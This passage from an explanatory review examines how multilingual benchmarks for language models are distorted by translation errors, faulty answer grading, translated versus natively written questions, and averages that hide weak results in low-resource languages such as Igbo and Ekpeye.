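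The comparison couldn't be repeated for Giriama, a language of about 700,000 people in Kenya, because translation systems kept mistaking it for Swahili. A native speaker translated the questions instead. The models averaged 47.6%, which is 36 points below English, and the best one, o1-preview, reached 64.3%.

A gap this large is probably mostly real, but its exact size is uncertain. Etori and colleagues used one Giriama translator and did not formally check translation quality. They also point out that Giriama may have no established words for terms such as "neurotransmitters", so the translator has to borrow or invent one. A model could fail a question because no Giriama speaker has used the key term before.

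### Machine-translated tests in 198 languages

Machine translation systems support many languages that have no professionally translated test. *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP* (Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues, 2024) examined whether machine translation could fill this gap. The team machine-translated the test data for four tasks into 198 languages and ran three multilingual models on the translations.

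The high-resource languages that researchers usually test represented other high-resource languages fairly well. But models did worse in the wider set of low-resource languages than in the few that researchers usually test, so the usual selection makes models look better at low-resource languages than they are.

Machine-translated tests are most trustworthy in languages where the translation system is good and human translations exist for comparison. They can give a rough picture of many languages at once, but a low score in one language may be due to poor translation, a weak model or both. The finding about low-resource languages has the same problem, since bad translations would also lower scores in the wider set.

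Errors can also raise scores. Thellmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that machine-translated tests may overestimate models' abilities, especially in low-resource languages. Machine translations often stay close to English word order, which might make them easier than naturally written text for a model that learned mainly from English.

### Why low-resource languages are hit hardest

Translation systems learn from the same kind of text as language models, so they tend to be weak in the same languages. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models with MultiQ* (2024) had native speakers check 200 machine-translated questions in each of 19 languages. The speakers accepted 99.0% of the Italian and German translations but only 60.0% of the Tagalog ones.

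Translation quality also varies by test. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), human raters found severe flaws in almost all of a sample of HellaSwag questions machine-translated into Icelandic, which ask for the best ending to a short text. They judged 20% of the sampled machine-translated ARC questions acceptable, compared with 55% in a version adapted for Iceland. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) likewise found many mistranslations in the EU20 version of HellaSwag and comparatively few in that of ARC.

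Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi found inconsistencies in the XNLI test set even though professionals had translated it. The effects were largest in low-resource languages (*Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*).

Errors in these languages are also harder to notice, partly because fewer people can check them. For *BabelArena* (2026), a test of AI agents in 23 languages, two human experts rated each sampled translation in the high-resource languages, but GPT-5.6-Sol rated the medium- and low-resource ones. The average ratings were 4.28 out of 5 for high-resource languages, 4.02 for medium-resource and 3.91 for low-resource. These averages are hard to compare because the raters differed, and a model may miss errors in a language it handles less well.

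People also expect low scores in low-resource languages. Peter and colleagues write that such gaps did not surprise them much, but that the drop in languages such as French led them to examine the test. If only Telugu had scored low, they might never have looked for a fault.

However, more translation errors don't necessarily account for a larger share of a model's mistakes. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that translation errors changed results even in Spanish, but it also points out that models make more real mistakes in languages with less data. In those languages, the share caused by translation could be larger or smaller than in Spanish.

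### Finding the faults

A good way to look for errors is to start with the questions that every strong model gets right in English but wrong in another language. This takes little work and is effective when models can solve nearly all of the test, as with MGSM. It works badly in a language where even the best models often fail, because the list of suspicious questions becomes too long. It also misses errors that models can work around by guessing what was meant, such as "Thursday" where the translation should say "Tuesday".

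Questions on this list are not always faulty. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages and Chinese, counts a task as solvable if at least one of nine runs succeeds. By this measure, 92% of the airline tasks were solvable in English, 82% in Indonesian and 96% in Chinese. The team inspected 16 tasks solved in English but not in another language, and found that the agents had mostly failed to finish all the required steps. Translation may have contributed, but it didn't seem to be the main cause.

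As another check, Agrawal and colleagues suggest running the same model on human and machine translations of the test. An unusually large difference in scores for one language is a reason to inspect its translations. The comparison can also reveal faults in the human translation, but it needs a machine translation system that supports the language.

Native speakers still find errors that automatic checks miss. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), language models translated English tests into Indian languages and Nepali, and a model then graded and corrected the translations. Native speakers reviewed a random 20% of the translations that passed and rejected 26.9% of that sample. Of the translations that still failed after correction, they found about 45% acceptable.

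Reviewers judged 95.9% of the translations they checked valid in Nepali, but only 49.2% in Urdu and 46.6% in Tamil. The amount of available data can't explain this order, since Tamil and Urdu both have more than Nepali. Some reviewers may have been stricter than others, so it would help to have two people check some of the same questions in each language.

The reviewers need the English original as well as the translation, because a fluent translation can still make a question invalid. One ARC question has the options R, rr, Rr and RR, which stand for different genes or combinations of genes. Indian scripts have no capital letters, so transliterating the options could make some of them identical. In other questions, a translation that weakened "except" or "not" would change which option is correct.

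Questions that were not translated from English also contain errors. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* checked MILU, a test based on Indian exams, and removed more than 2,200 incomplete questions and 480 that referred to a missing figure or passage. After the full clean-up, the scores of three models rose by 1.4 to 1.6 points, with the largest gains in the languages that had needed the most corrections. *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation* checked recent French and Telugu tests by hand and also found several errors.

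### Checking the grader

Researchers can detect some extraction faults by reporting how often the program finds no answer. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) publishes this rate for each model and task. On ARC-Challenge, it was 97.6% for the smallest EuroLLM model and 0.0% for the next size up, so a low score for the smaller one would be very weak evidence of how much science it knows. Publishing the same rate for each language would show whether a low score in Korean or Bengali could be due to failed extraction.

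This rate would not have caught the French problem, because the program did find a number when it misread 2.000 as 2. The Indian-language team found similar faults in IndicIFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer. One checker replaced letters outside the basic Latin alphabet with random Latin letters and then counted them. For 2,171 items, the program never enforced one of the instructions but still produced normal-looking scores. The surest check is for someone who reads the language to grade a few dozen replies by hand and compare the results with the program's.

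Better extraction programs handle local number formats. The one in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) treats the comma as a decimal point in nine languages, including French, German and Icelandic, and converts Devanagari and Arabic-Indic digits. It also finds numbers in the model's working, which helps show whether the model misread the question or made a mistake later. It doesn't recognize numbers written as words.

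Some low scores on questions with unfamiliar digits reflect the model's own mistakes rather than grading errors. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that models' accuracy drops substantially when the same arithmetic problem uses digits from a less common script. Worked examples, or a list showing the value of each digit, greatly reduced the loss. To separate model mistakes from grading errors, researchers can give the model the same Bengali question with Bengali digits and with 0–9, and accept both kinds of digit in the answer. Any remaining difference in scores comes from how the model reads the numbers.

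## Do questions written in the language give different results from translated ones?

Questions written in a language can give very different scores from translated ones, even when the translation is good. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) found differences of up to 22 points for GPT-4o in a single language. Model rankings usually change much less.

### What a flawless translation leaves in place

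One MMLU question asks which of four statements about U.S. voting behavior is inaccurate. A perfect Swahili translation would still be about American voters, while a Swahili speaker is more likely to ask about elections in Kenya or Tanzania. The phrasing may also differ, because a translated sentence can be correct and still follow English word order.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025), in *Global MMLU*, measured how much of MMLU depends on local knowledge. They took 50 English questions from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. At least three annotators tagged each question for whether answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, a region or an English dialect. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators chose the same tag, and as neutral otherwise.

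By this rule, 28% of the questions were culturally sensitive. The share was 68% in the humanities but only 2–3% in science and mathematics. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, and North America for 64.5% of the region tags. The paper's introduction gives 28% as the share of questions that need Western knowledge, which is slightly too high because the 28% includes questions about other cultures.

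The label is also broad, because the annotators' instructions include philosophical concepts, logical fallacies and imperial units under cultural or regional knowledge. A philosophy student in Seoul may know Hume as well as one in London does, so a "sensitive" question is not always harder for people outside the West.

### How far did the rankings move?

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then on the neutral and sensitive questions separately. They report average shifts of 3.7 positions on the neutral questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. These figures add up the moves of all 14 models in a language, so the average model moved only about 0.3 places on neutral questions and 0.5 on sensitive ones. In Chinese, for example, 12 models moved a total of 16 places on the sensitive questions. The largest single move was five places, by Qwen 2.5 32B in Malagasy.

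Part of the difference between 3.7 and 7.3 comes from the number of questions of each type, not from culture. Neutral questions make up 72% of the full set, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the full ranking. There are also fewer sensitive questions (792, compared with 2,058 neutral ones), so chance has more effect on a ranking based on them.

The sensitive and neutral questions also cover different subjects. Humanities make up 56% of the sensitive questions, while science and mathematics make up 45% of the neutral ones. A model that is relatively strong in mathematics would score lower on the sensitive questions regardless of what it knew about Western culture. The mix of subjects does affect the scores. Models did better on the sensitive questions than on the neutral ones in the full set, but worse in Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each type and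 a more even mix of subjects.

All of these questions were first written in English, so even the sensitive ones can't show how a model would do on questions that speakers of other languages wrote.

### Local and translated questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev designed MultiLoKo to compare results on questions written in a language with results on translated ones. For each of 31 languages, including English, they started from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages. Annotators rated how local each topic was, and the team dropped topics known worldwide, such as YouTube. Native speakers then wrote 500 short-answer questions per language, and two other people answered each question as a check.

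Human translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages and the other languages' questions into English. Google Translate did the same, so the effect of using human or machine translation can be measured separately. The published results use half of the questions, 250 per language. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches one on a list.

These are the results for the three best of 11 models, in percentage points except for the average, which is a percentage:

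| Model | Average over languages, local questions | Best language minus worst | Local questions: own language minus English | Own language: local minus translated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4 | 34.8 | +6.1 | −21 to +15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3 | 39.2 | +6.4 | −13 to +17 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0 | 48.8 | +3.1 | −22 to +14 |

The last column compares two sets of questions in the same language, one about local topics and one translated from English. GPT-4o scored 22 points lower on the local questions in one language and 14 points higher in another. (The paper defines the sign of this difference in two conflicting ways, but only this one fits its finding that the models' ranking stayed the same.) With 250 questions in each set, chance alone could produce a difference of about 8 points, so the largest differences are real, but many of the smaller ones may not be.

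The differences almost cancel out across languages, averaging less than one point for each of these models. But using local questions instead of translated ones can change which languages appear to need work, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss this reason to prefer them. For Gemini, the correlation between the two rankings of languages from easiest to hardest was only 0.54.

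The models also did better on local questions when they were asked in the local language than when they were asked in a human translation into English (fourth column of the table), as Gemini 2.5 Pro did on CulturALL.

Using Google Translate instead of human translators lowered every model's average on the translated questions. Gemini lost 4.4 points on average and more than 20 in one language. But in Russian, Swedish and Urdu, scores were generally higher with machine translation. Singh and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones. They suggest that models learn low-resource languages largely from machine-translated text, so machine-translated questions resemble their training data more closely. If so, a badly phrased machine-translated test could overstate how well a model understands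 Yoruba as people write it.

### Do both kinds of question rank models alike?

On MultiLoKo, the 11 models ranked in the same order with local and translated questions. This is not very surprising, because their average scores ranged from 2.5% to 34.4% and the ranking combined all the languages.

Thellmann and colleagues compared how 29 models ranked on DeepL's translations of MMLU and on natively written tests, separately for Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair of models is in the same order on both tests and 0 when the orders match no more often than chance.

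| Natively written test | Agreement with translated MMLU | Models shared by the two top fives |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish entrance and licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| Lithuanian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.87 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship test | 0.82 | 3 |
| Estonian exams (INCLUDE) | 0.72 | 3 |
| Questions about Swedish people and events | 0.51 | 3 |

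Ignoring ties, a value of 0.89 means the tests put about 95% of the pairs in the same order, and 0.51 means about 76%. Agreement was highest for school and professional exams, which cover much of the same material as MMLU.

Local content alone doesn't explain the low values. About 95% of the Danish citizenship questions require culture-specific knowledge, yet the agreement is 0.82. The Swedish questions at the bottom of the table are the only ones without answer options, so their format may partly explain their low value. The Estonian INCLUDE test has only 224 questions, so its lower value may partly reflect chance.

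The 29 models range from under 2 billion parameters to more than 70 billion, and almost any test would separate the largest from the smallest. Translated MMLU is less useful for choosing between two models of similar strength, especially if they will answer questions about local matters. It may also be a poor guide to what users prefer. Lin and colleagues cite a survey in which local people's judgments of models had a correlation of 0.68 with natively built tests and 0.47 with translated ones.

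### Reasoning problems by native speakers

MultiLoKo tests knowledge of facts, while *MultiNRC* tests reasoning, with 1,055 problems that native speakers wrote in French, Spanish and Chinese. In one problem, a Spanish speaker is going to Cancún for Candlemas in 2026 and wants two full weekends at the beach. Choosing the flights requires knowing that the holiday falls on February 2, then working out that the traveler should leave on Friday, January 30 and return on Monday, February 9.

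The other categories are wordplay, problems about the language itself, and mathematics that depends on local knowledge, such as the French practice of buying a house by paying its elderly occupant a monthly sum for life. The test includes only problems that at least three of five leading models failed. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders more than 95% of the time.

The best of 14 models, o3-pro, solved 49.0% of the problems. Combining the published category scores gives these results by language, in percent:

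| Model | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 59.4 | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 39.6 | 47.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 39.1 |

The 17-point difference between o3-pro's French and Spanish scores is hard to explain by training data, since both languages have plenty. The Spanish problems may be harder, but difficulty can't fully explain the models' scores, because it would affect all the models in roughly the same way. DeepSeek's French score was as low as its Spanish one, and its Chinese score was much higher, so part of the variation in its scores must come from the model.

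The English versions of the problems require the same reasoning. Using them raised the 14 models' average mathematics score by 19.1 points for Spanish, 12.5 for Chinese and 1.0 for French. The average cultural score rose less for Spanish and Chinese, by 3.5 and 1.4 points, and fell by 5.0 for French.

The way the team chose the problems would produce some improvement by itself, because a model that fails a problem partly through bad luck will do better on average when it tries again, in any language. But the cultural problems went through the same filter and gained little, so this selection effect is unlikely to explain a gain of 19 points. The team suggests that models find the background facts needed for mathematical problems more easily in English, whereas the cultural problems depend on details that models often don't know in either language.

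### Does translated phrasing inflate scores?

Many researchers believe that translated tests make models look better than they are, because leftover English sentence patterns help a model that learned mostly from English. Lin and colleagues call this advantage the translation tax and define it with a version of the test that doesn't exist, the same questions as a Chinese writer would have phrased them:

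score on the translated test − score on the naturally phrased test = translation tax + effect of translation errors

The first term on the right is positive if English patterns help, and the second is usually negative because errors make questions harder. Nobody can observe the score on naturally phrased questions, so Lin and colleagues used three indirect estimates.

In the experiment described earlier, three OpenAI models scored an average of 2.2 points lower on English questions that had been translated into Chinese and back than on the originals. Back-translation is meant to remove some of the original English patterns, so the drop in score should show how much those patterns helped. Without GPT-5.4-mini, which often returned no readable answer, the drop was 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval (−0.8 to 3.9) included zero.

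The estimate can be too high or too low. Errors in translating back into English lower the score, which looks like a tax. English patterns that survive in the Chinese could inflate a Chinese score, but they may also survive the translation back, in which case they don't affect the comparison.

**Ratings of each question.** At least two bilingual people were supposed to rate how easily they could recognize the English source behind each Chinese question. If English patterns help, models should gain most on the questions with the highest ratings. Instead, a single language model rated 30 questions, and only 26 ratings were complete. GPT-4o got the same result on the original and back-translated versions of 25 of those 26 questions, so there was almost no difference for the ratings to predict. Lin and colleagues treat this as a trial of the method, and it provides very little evidence about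 whether the tax exists.

Scores on the Chinese MMLU were compared with scores on 545 natively written questions from Chinese regional exams, taken from INCLUDE. If translation inflated every model's score, every difference in the last column would be positive.

| Model | Translated MMLU | Chinese exams | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 78.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 64.5 | +2.9 |
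| GPT-5.4-mini | 80.3 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 76.7 | 84.5 | −7.8 |
| Qwen-max | 72.7 | 85.1 | −12.5 |
| GLM-4.5 | 61.2 | 57.2 | +4.0 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Only DeepSeek and Qwen show score differences between the two tests that are clearly larger than chance, and both did worse on the translated test. This could be because they are better at Chinese or because they are more familiar with Chinese exam topics, since the two tests contain different questions.

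The estimates disagree because they come from different comparisons, none of which changes only the phrasing of the Chinese. Back-translation changes the English wording and adds new errors, the ratings are used to find a pattern within one test, and the exam comparison replaces the questions.

Lin and colleagues had a DeepSeek model rewrite 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content. Five models scored 2.5 points higher on the rewritten questions, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 7.1. The team left out GLM-4.5 because only about a third of its replies were readable. In an earlier run, a bug that printed the option letters twice made rewriting appear to affect American and Chinese models differently.

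After the rewriting, scores rose by 10.3 points on questions that Lin and colleagues expected to contain many traces of translation and fell by 1.5 points on those with few. They take this as a sign that awkward phrasing matters for some questions, but the way they chose the groups makes this doubtful. The first group contains questions that all three OpenAI models answered correctly in English but at least one missed in Chinese. The second contains questions that all three answered correctly in both languages. On a second attempt, those models' scores can rise on the first group but can only stay the same or fall on the second, even if the rewriting has no effect. Running the unchanged Chinese questions a second time would show how much of the difference is chance.

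The rewriting experiment does not support the idea that translated phrasing generally inflates scores. If anything, the more natural versions scored slightly higher. But the experiment covers only Chinese, which these models handle well. English patterns might help more in a language where a model depends more on its English, such as Yoruba.

### Valid for a language or comparable across languages

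A natively written test is a better measure of how well a model serves speakers of a language, because it can cover what they would ask and how they would phrase it. But its scores can't be compared directly across languages, because the questions Swahili speakers write may be harder or easier than the ones Korean speakers write. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* makes this criticism of INCLUDE. A parallel test avoids the problem, but its questions tend to matter most to English speakers.

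Tagalog had the second-highest average score of the 31 languages in MultiLoKo, although it has far less training data than most of the others. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog questions were simpler.

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) explicitly warns against using its test to rank languages. The test has 2,278 questions by 261 experts in 12 languages used in India, including English and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI plans to use it to track the progress of related models over time. Comparisons between different companies' models also need care, because OpenAI kept only questions that most of its own models had failed, which may put those models at a disadvantage.

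Translating the local questions into English is a partial check on their difficulty. In MultiLoKo, Bengali rose from 26th place to 4th when models received its questions in English, and Hindi rose from 14th to 5th. Bengali's low score was therefore mainly due to the language, as its questions were comparatively easy. Most languages hardly moved, so their scores depended more on the questions or on what the models knew about the topics. The check can't separate those two causes, because a model that knows little about Cambodia will do badly on questions about it in both Khmer and English.

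### Amharic, Arabic and Japanese proverbs

*ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) shows the pitfalls of comparing natively written tests. Each question describes an everyday scene and asks which of four proverbs fits it. In a Japanese example, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the right answer is "Tap the stone bridge before crossing", which means "look before you leap". The proverbs come from existing collections, but a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated the scenes.

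Haj Ahmed and Grissom tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. Guessing would give 25%.

| | Amharic | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 41.3% | 70.1% | 93.0% |
| Best model | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B | Aya Expanse 32B |
| Score of Gemma 3 27B | 41.3% | 70.1% | 86.0% |
| Test questions | 716 | 1,222 | 100 |
| Proverbs in the whole collection | 484 | 822 | 69 |

The best scores differ by 52 points, but they don't all come from the same model. For Gemma alone, the spread is 45 points.

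The Japanese result is also imprecise. With 100 questions, the margin of error around a score of 93% runs from about 86% to 97%, and the true uncertainty is larger. The pipeline writes about ten scenes for each proverb and puts 15% of the proverbs in the test, so the Japanese questions probably cover only about ten proverbs. A model that knows those ten well could score above 90% without knowing Japanese proverbs well in general.

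The Japanese test may also be easier. The program picks wrong answers that resemble the right one, and it will find fewer close matches among 69 proverbs than among 822. Some Japanese proverbs also have English or Chinese equivalents, such as "one stone, two birds". Nine of the 14 models scored higher in Japanese than on a similar English test, which contradicts the paper's claim that models struggle on all three native tests. This comparison is also rough, because the English test has five options instead of four.

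The Amharic score could be low because the models read Amharic badly, because GPT-OSS-120B writes it badly, or both. Three other language models, acting as judges, flagged 37.6% of the Amharic test questions as possibly faulty. Removing those questions changed the scores of the five best models by no more than 1.3 points. This is weak evidence that faulty questions aren't to blame, because the judges also had trouble with Amharic. A native speaker read 100 of the scenes and found them coherent, which is stronger evidence.

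Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the spread reflects real differences in the models' command of the three languages. Some of it surely does, since most models were close to guessing in Amharic. But the size of the spread can't be trusted without knowing how hard each test is for people. If Amharic and Japanese speakers each scored 95% on the test in their own language, most of the difference would come from the models, but if Amharic speakers scored 60% instead, much of it would come from the test.

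To measure each model's general ability in a language, Thellmann and colleagues used Belebele, a reading test with the same passages and questions in 122 language variants. Running the 14 models on its Amharic, Arabic and Japanese versions would show how much of the spread remains when the questions are the same.

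## How does an average over languages hide a failure?

If a model falls d points short in one of n languages, its average over those languages drops by only d/n points. An average can also favor a method that does worse in a large minority of languages, and it depends heavily on which languages the test includes.

### Dividing by the number of languages

Suppose a model scores 90% in each of 42 languages on a four-option multiple-choice test, and then its score in one language falls to 25%, the level of random guessing. The model has lost all measurable ability in that language, but its average falls by only 65/42, or about 1.5 points. Two good models often differ by about that much, so a reader who sees 90.0% and 88.5% could easily think that one model is slightly weaker everywhere.

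The same collapse is much easier to see in a small test:

| Languages in the test | Fall in the average, in points |
|---|---|
| 6 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 42 | 1.5 |
| 131 | 0.5 |

The last row is close to a real case. *Global PIQA* (2025) includes a parallel test of about 100 four-option questions on everyday reasoning in each of 131 language varieties. In results from 2026, some commercial models averaged over 90%. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100% in English and 32% in Ekpeye, a language of southern Nigeria. With so few questions, 32% could easily come from guessing. The 68-point gap lowers the model's average by about half a point. All seven commercial models scored between 18% and 33% in their worst language, which was Ekpeye for six of them and Bambara for the other.

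Faulty questions are unlikely to explain the Ekpeye scores, because at least one native speaker corrected or verified every translation. The models also did badly on a separate set of questions supplied by Ekpeye speakers, where the best score was at most 70% and guessing would give 50%.

An average gap also doesn't show how the gap is distributed across languages. If a model's average gap to English is 4.4 points over 41 languages, its gaps add up to about 180 points. It could be 4.4 points behind in every language, or it could match its English score in 38 languages and be 60 points behind in the other three.

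### Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Global-MMLU

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a long document with test results and safety findings. In February 2026, Anthropic included Global-MMLU scores for English and 41 other languages in the card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The card gives both the average gap and the worst gap for five models:

| Model | Average over 42 languages | Average gap to English | Worst gap | Language with the worst gap |
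|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.7% | −4.4 | −16.2 | Igbo |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9% | −5.4 | −19.9 | Yoruba |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.1% | −3.9 | −13.2 | Igbo |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.8% | −2.7 | −8.2 | Yoruba |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.1% | −3.1 | −10.7 | Yoruba |

For every model, the worst gap is at least three times the average gap. Anthropic also lists the scores for the 12 languages it classes as low-resource:

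| Language | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | Sonnet 4.6, gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 77.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 88.1 | −16.2 |
| Chichewa | 75.9 | 78.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 | 88.0 | −14.2 |
| Yoruba | 73.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 | 82.4 | 86.2 | −12.6 |
| Shona | 79.5 | 82.2 | 85.3 | 87.4 | 89.3 | −10.7 |
| Somali | 78.5 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 87.9 | 90.0 | −10.6 |
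| Malagasy | 80.9 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 | −9.0 |
| Hausa | 78.8 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 86.7 | 88.8 | −8.8 |
| Amharic | 85.7 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 90.3 | −6.2 |
| Kyrgyz | 84.2 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 86.6 | 88.3 | −6.0 |
| Swahili | 84.3 | 87.0 | 88.9 | 88.7 | 90.6 | −5.9 |
| Sinhala | 86.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 92.2 | −4.8 |
| Nepali | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 91.8 | −3.8 |

These languages make up only 29% of those compared with English but account for about 62% of Sonnet 4.6's total shortfall from English. The differences between models are also concentrated in these languages. The five models' averages are within 4 points of each other, while their Yoruba scores span 13 points.

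Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro have the same average, 90.1%. Opus 4.6 is 0.8 points ahead in English and 0.7 ahead in both the high-resource and mid-resource groups. GPT-5.2 Pro is ahead in 10 of the 12 low-resource languages, by more than 4 points in Igbo, Chichewa and Somali. The equal averages hide this difference, which matters to someone choosing a model for users in Nigeria or Malawi.

An average can also hide a decline in one language. From Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, the average rose by 0.8 points and the Yoruba score by 7.1, while the Igbo score fell by 1.2. Some of these changes may come from the test settings, because Sonnet 4.5 was limited to 1,024 reasoning tokens and Sonnet 4.6 ran at maximum effort.

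Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on this test at maximum effort than with reasoning turned off. Anthropic reports this gain only as an overall figure, so the gain in Igbo could have been 2 points or 20.

Faulty translations probably explain only part of the large gaps. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.3 points lower on the Igbo questions than on the English ones. If translation faults lower both models' scores by about the same amount, they can account for at most about 6 points of Sonnet 4.6's 16.2-point gap.

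### The choice of languages

The same system card has results for MILU, the test based on Indian exams, in English and ten Indian languages. Sonnet 4.6 had an average gap of 2.3 points and a worst gap of only 4.7, in Malayalam. In Hindi, it scored 1.1 points higher than in English.

The languages tested are probably the main reason for the smaller gaps on MILU, since Sonnet 4.6 also had small gaps on Global-MMLU in two other South Asian languages, Nepali (3.8 points) and Sinhala (4.8). MILU also has different questions from Global-MMLU, which may contribute. Leaving the 12 low-resource languages out of Global-MMLU would reduce the average gap to about 2.3 points, the same as on MILU, and raise the average score from 88.7% to 90.7%.

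The choice of test can also change which model looks better. Sonnet 4.6 scores slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Pro on MILU (89.6% against 89.2%) but lower on Global-MMLU (88.7% against 90.1%). The main results table in the card uses a third test, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages other than English. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% on it and Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.5%. A reader would conclude from MMMLU that the newer model had made no progress in other languages, and from Global-MMLU that it had improved a little.

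Some averages leave out the weakest languages. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.6 responded harmlessly to 99.4% of requests that broke its rules, but Anthropic tested only seven languages, none of which is in the low-resource table.

Researchers often choose languages because test data already exists for them. *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages* (2024) compared these convenience samples with samples chosen systematically to cover different kinds of grammar. The convenience samples consistently overestimated performance across all the languages in the dataset, while the systematic samples reflected it well.

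Even a long list of languages may be unbalanced. *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?* (Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues, 2024) examined 110 papers that described their languages as typologically diverse, meaning varied in structure. The papers that named their languages used a median of 11. English, German, Russian and Finnish were the most common, and no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. A language also gets more weight in an average when a test includes several of its varieties. Global PIQA's parallel test includes 13 varieties of Arabic, so Arabic has 13 times the weight of Ekpeye, which appears once.

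To measure the effect of a lopsided selection of languages, Ploeger and colleagues reweighted published results from XTREME-R, an extended version of XTREME. They grouped the languages by whether words change mainly through prefixes or suffixes and gave each group equal weight. This lowered 21 of 25 averages. The largest drop was on Tatoeba, a task of matching sentences with their translations, where XLM-R's average fell from 77.3 to 64.9.

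That fall of 12.4 points is partly due to the new weights. Of the 41 Tatoeba languages, 28 belong to one group, while two other groups contain a single language each, with scores of 31.3 and 58.6. These two languages make up a third of the new average. The new figure is therefore no more correct than the old one, but the size of the change is a good reason to distrust any single average over these languages. The models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

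### When the better average belongs to the worse method

*Average Is Not Enough* (Pikuliak and Šimko, 2023) gives an example of a misleading comparison. It reanalyzes results from *Massively Multilingual Transfer for NER* (Rahimi, Li and Cohn, 2019) on finding the names of people, places and organizations in text in 41 languages.

Method A combines the predictions of models trained on other languages and needs no labelled examples in the target language. Method B trains on a small number of labelled sentences in the target language and uses no other language. The table shows some of the scores, on a scale from 0 to 100:

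| Language | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 79 | 62 |
| Catalan | 79 | 62 |
| Persian | 52 | 74 |
| Greek | 34 | 61 |
| Tamil | 25 | 54 |
| **Average over 41 languages** | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| **Standard deviation** | 13.7 | 5.2 |

Method A has the higher average, but Pikuliak and Šimko found that it was ahead only in one cluster of mostly European languages. Most of these languages are Germanic, Romance or Slavic, and a few are neighbors such as Hungarian. Method B did better in languages including Arabic, Hebrew, Persian, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Vietnamese, and in five European languages that don't use the Latin alphabet: Greek, Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian and Ukrainian.

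The languages in this set favor Method A in two ways. Germanic, Romance and Slavic languages make up 55% of the set, so Method A can draw on many related languages when it works on Danish or Catalan. These three families also have most of the weight in the average.

The mix of languages can determine which method has the higher average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Method A is 12 points ahead of another method in 27 languages and 16 points behind in the other 14. Its average over the 41 languages is then 2.4 points higher, the same lead as in the real results. If the two groups were equal in size, its average would be 2 points lower than the other method's.

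Pikuliak and Šimko say that they cherry-picked this case because the bias is so obvious, and they expect less of it in most papers. They also call the comparison unfair in a sense, because the two methods learn from such different material. In their other, less dramatic case, a multilingual model averaged 96.6% at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on in 21 languages, and a simple model without help from other languages averaged 96.4%. Nearly all the languages in which the multilingual model won were Germanic, Romance or Slavic, and the simple model did better in most languages outside those groups.

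An average can also hide failures in a comparison of translate-test with native-language evaluation. In Wu and colleagues' results for Llama on MMLU-ProX, translation raised the average score slightly even though it lowered the score in seven of nine languages.

Averages can also mislead when some systems don't support every language. *CommonLID* (2026), a test of programs that identify the language of a text, points out that a program always scores zero in a language it doesn't cover. A simple average therefore favors programs that cover many languages, but one that covers fewer languages more reliably may be more useful in practice.

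### English, tiers and missing replies

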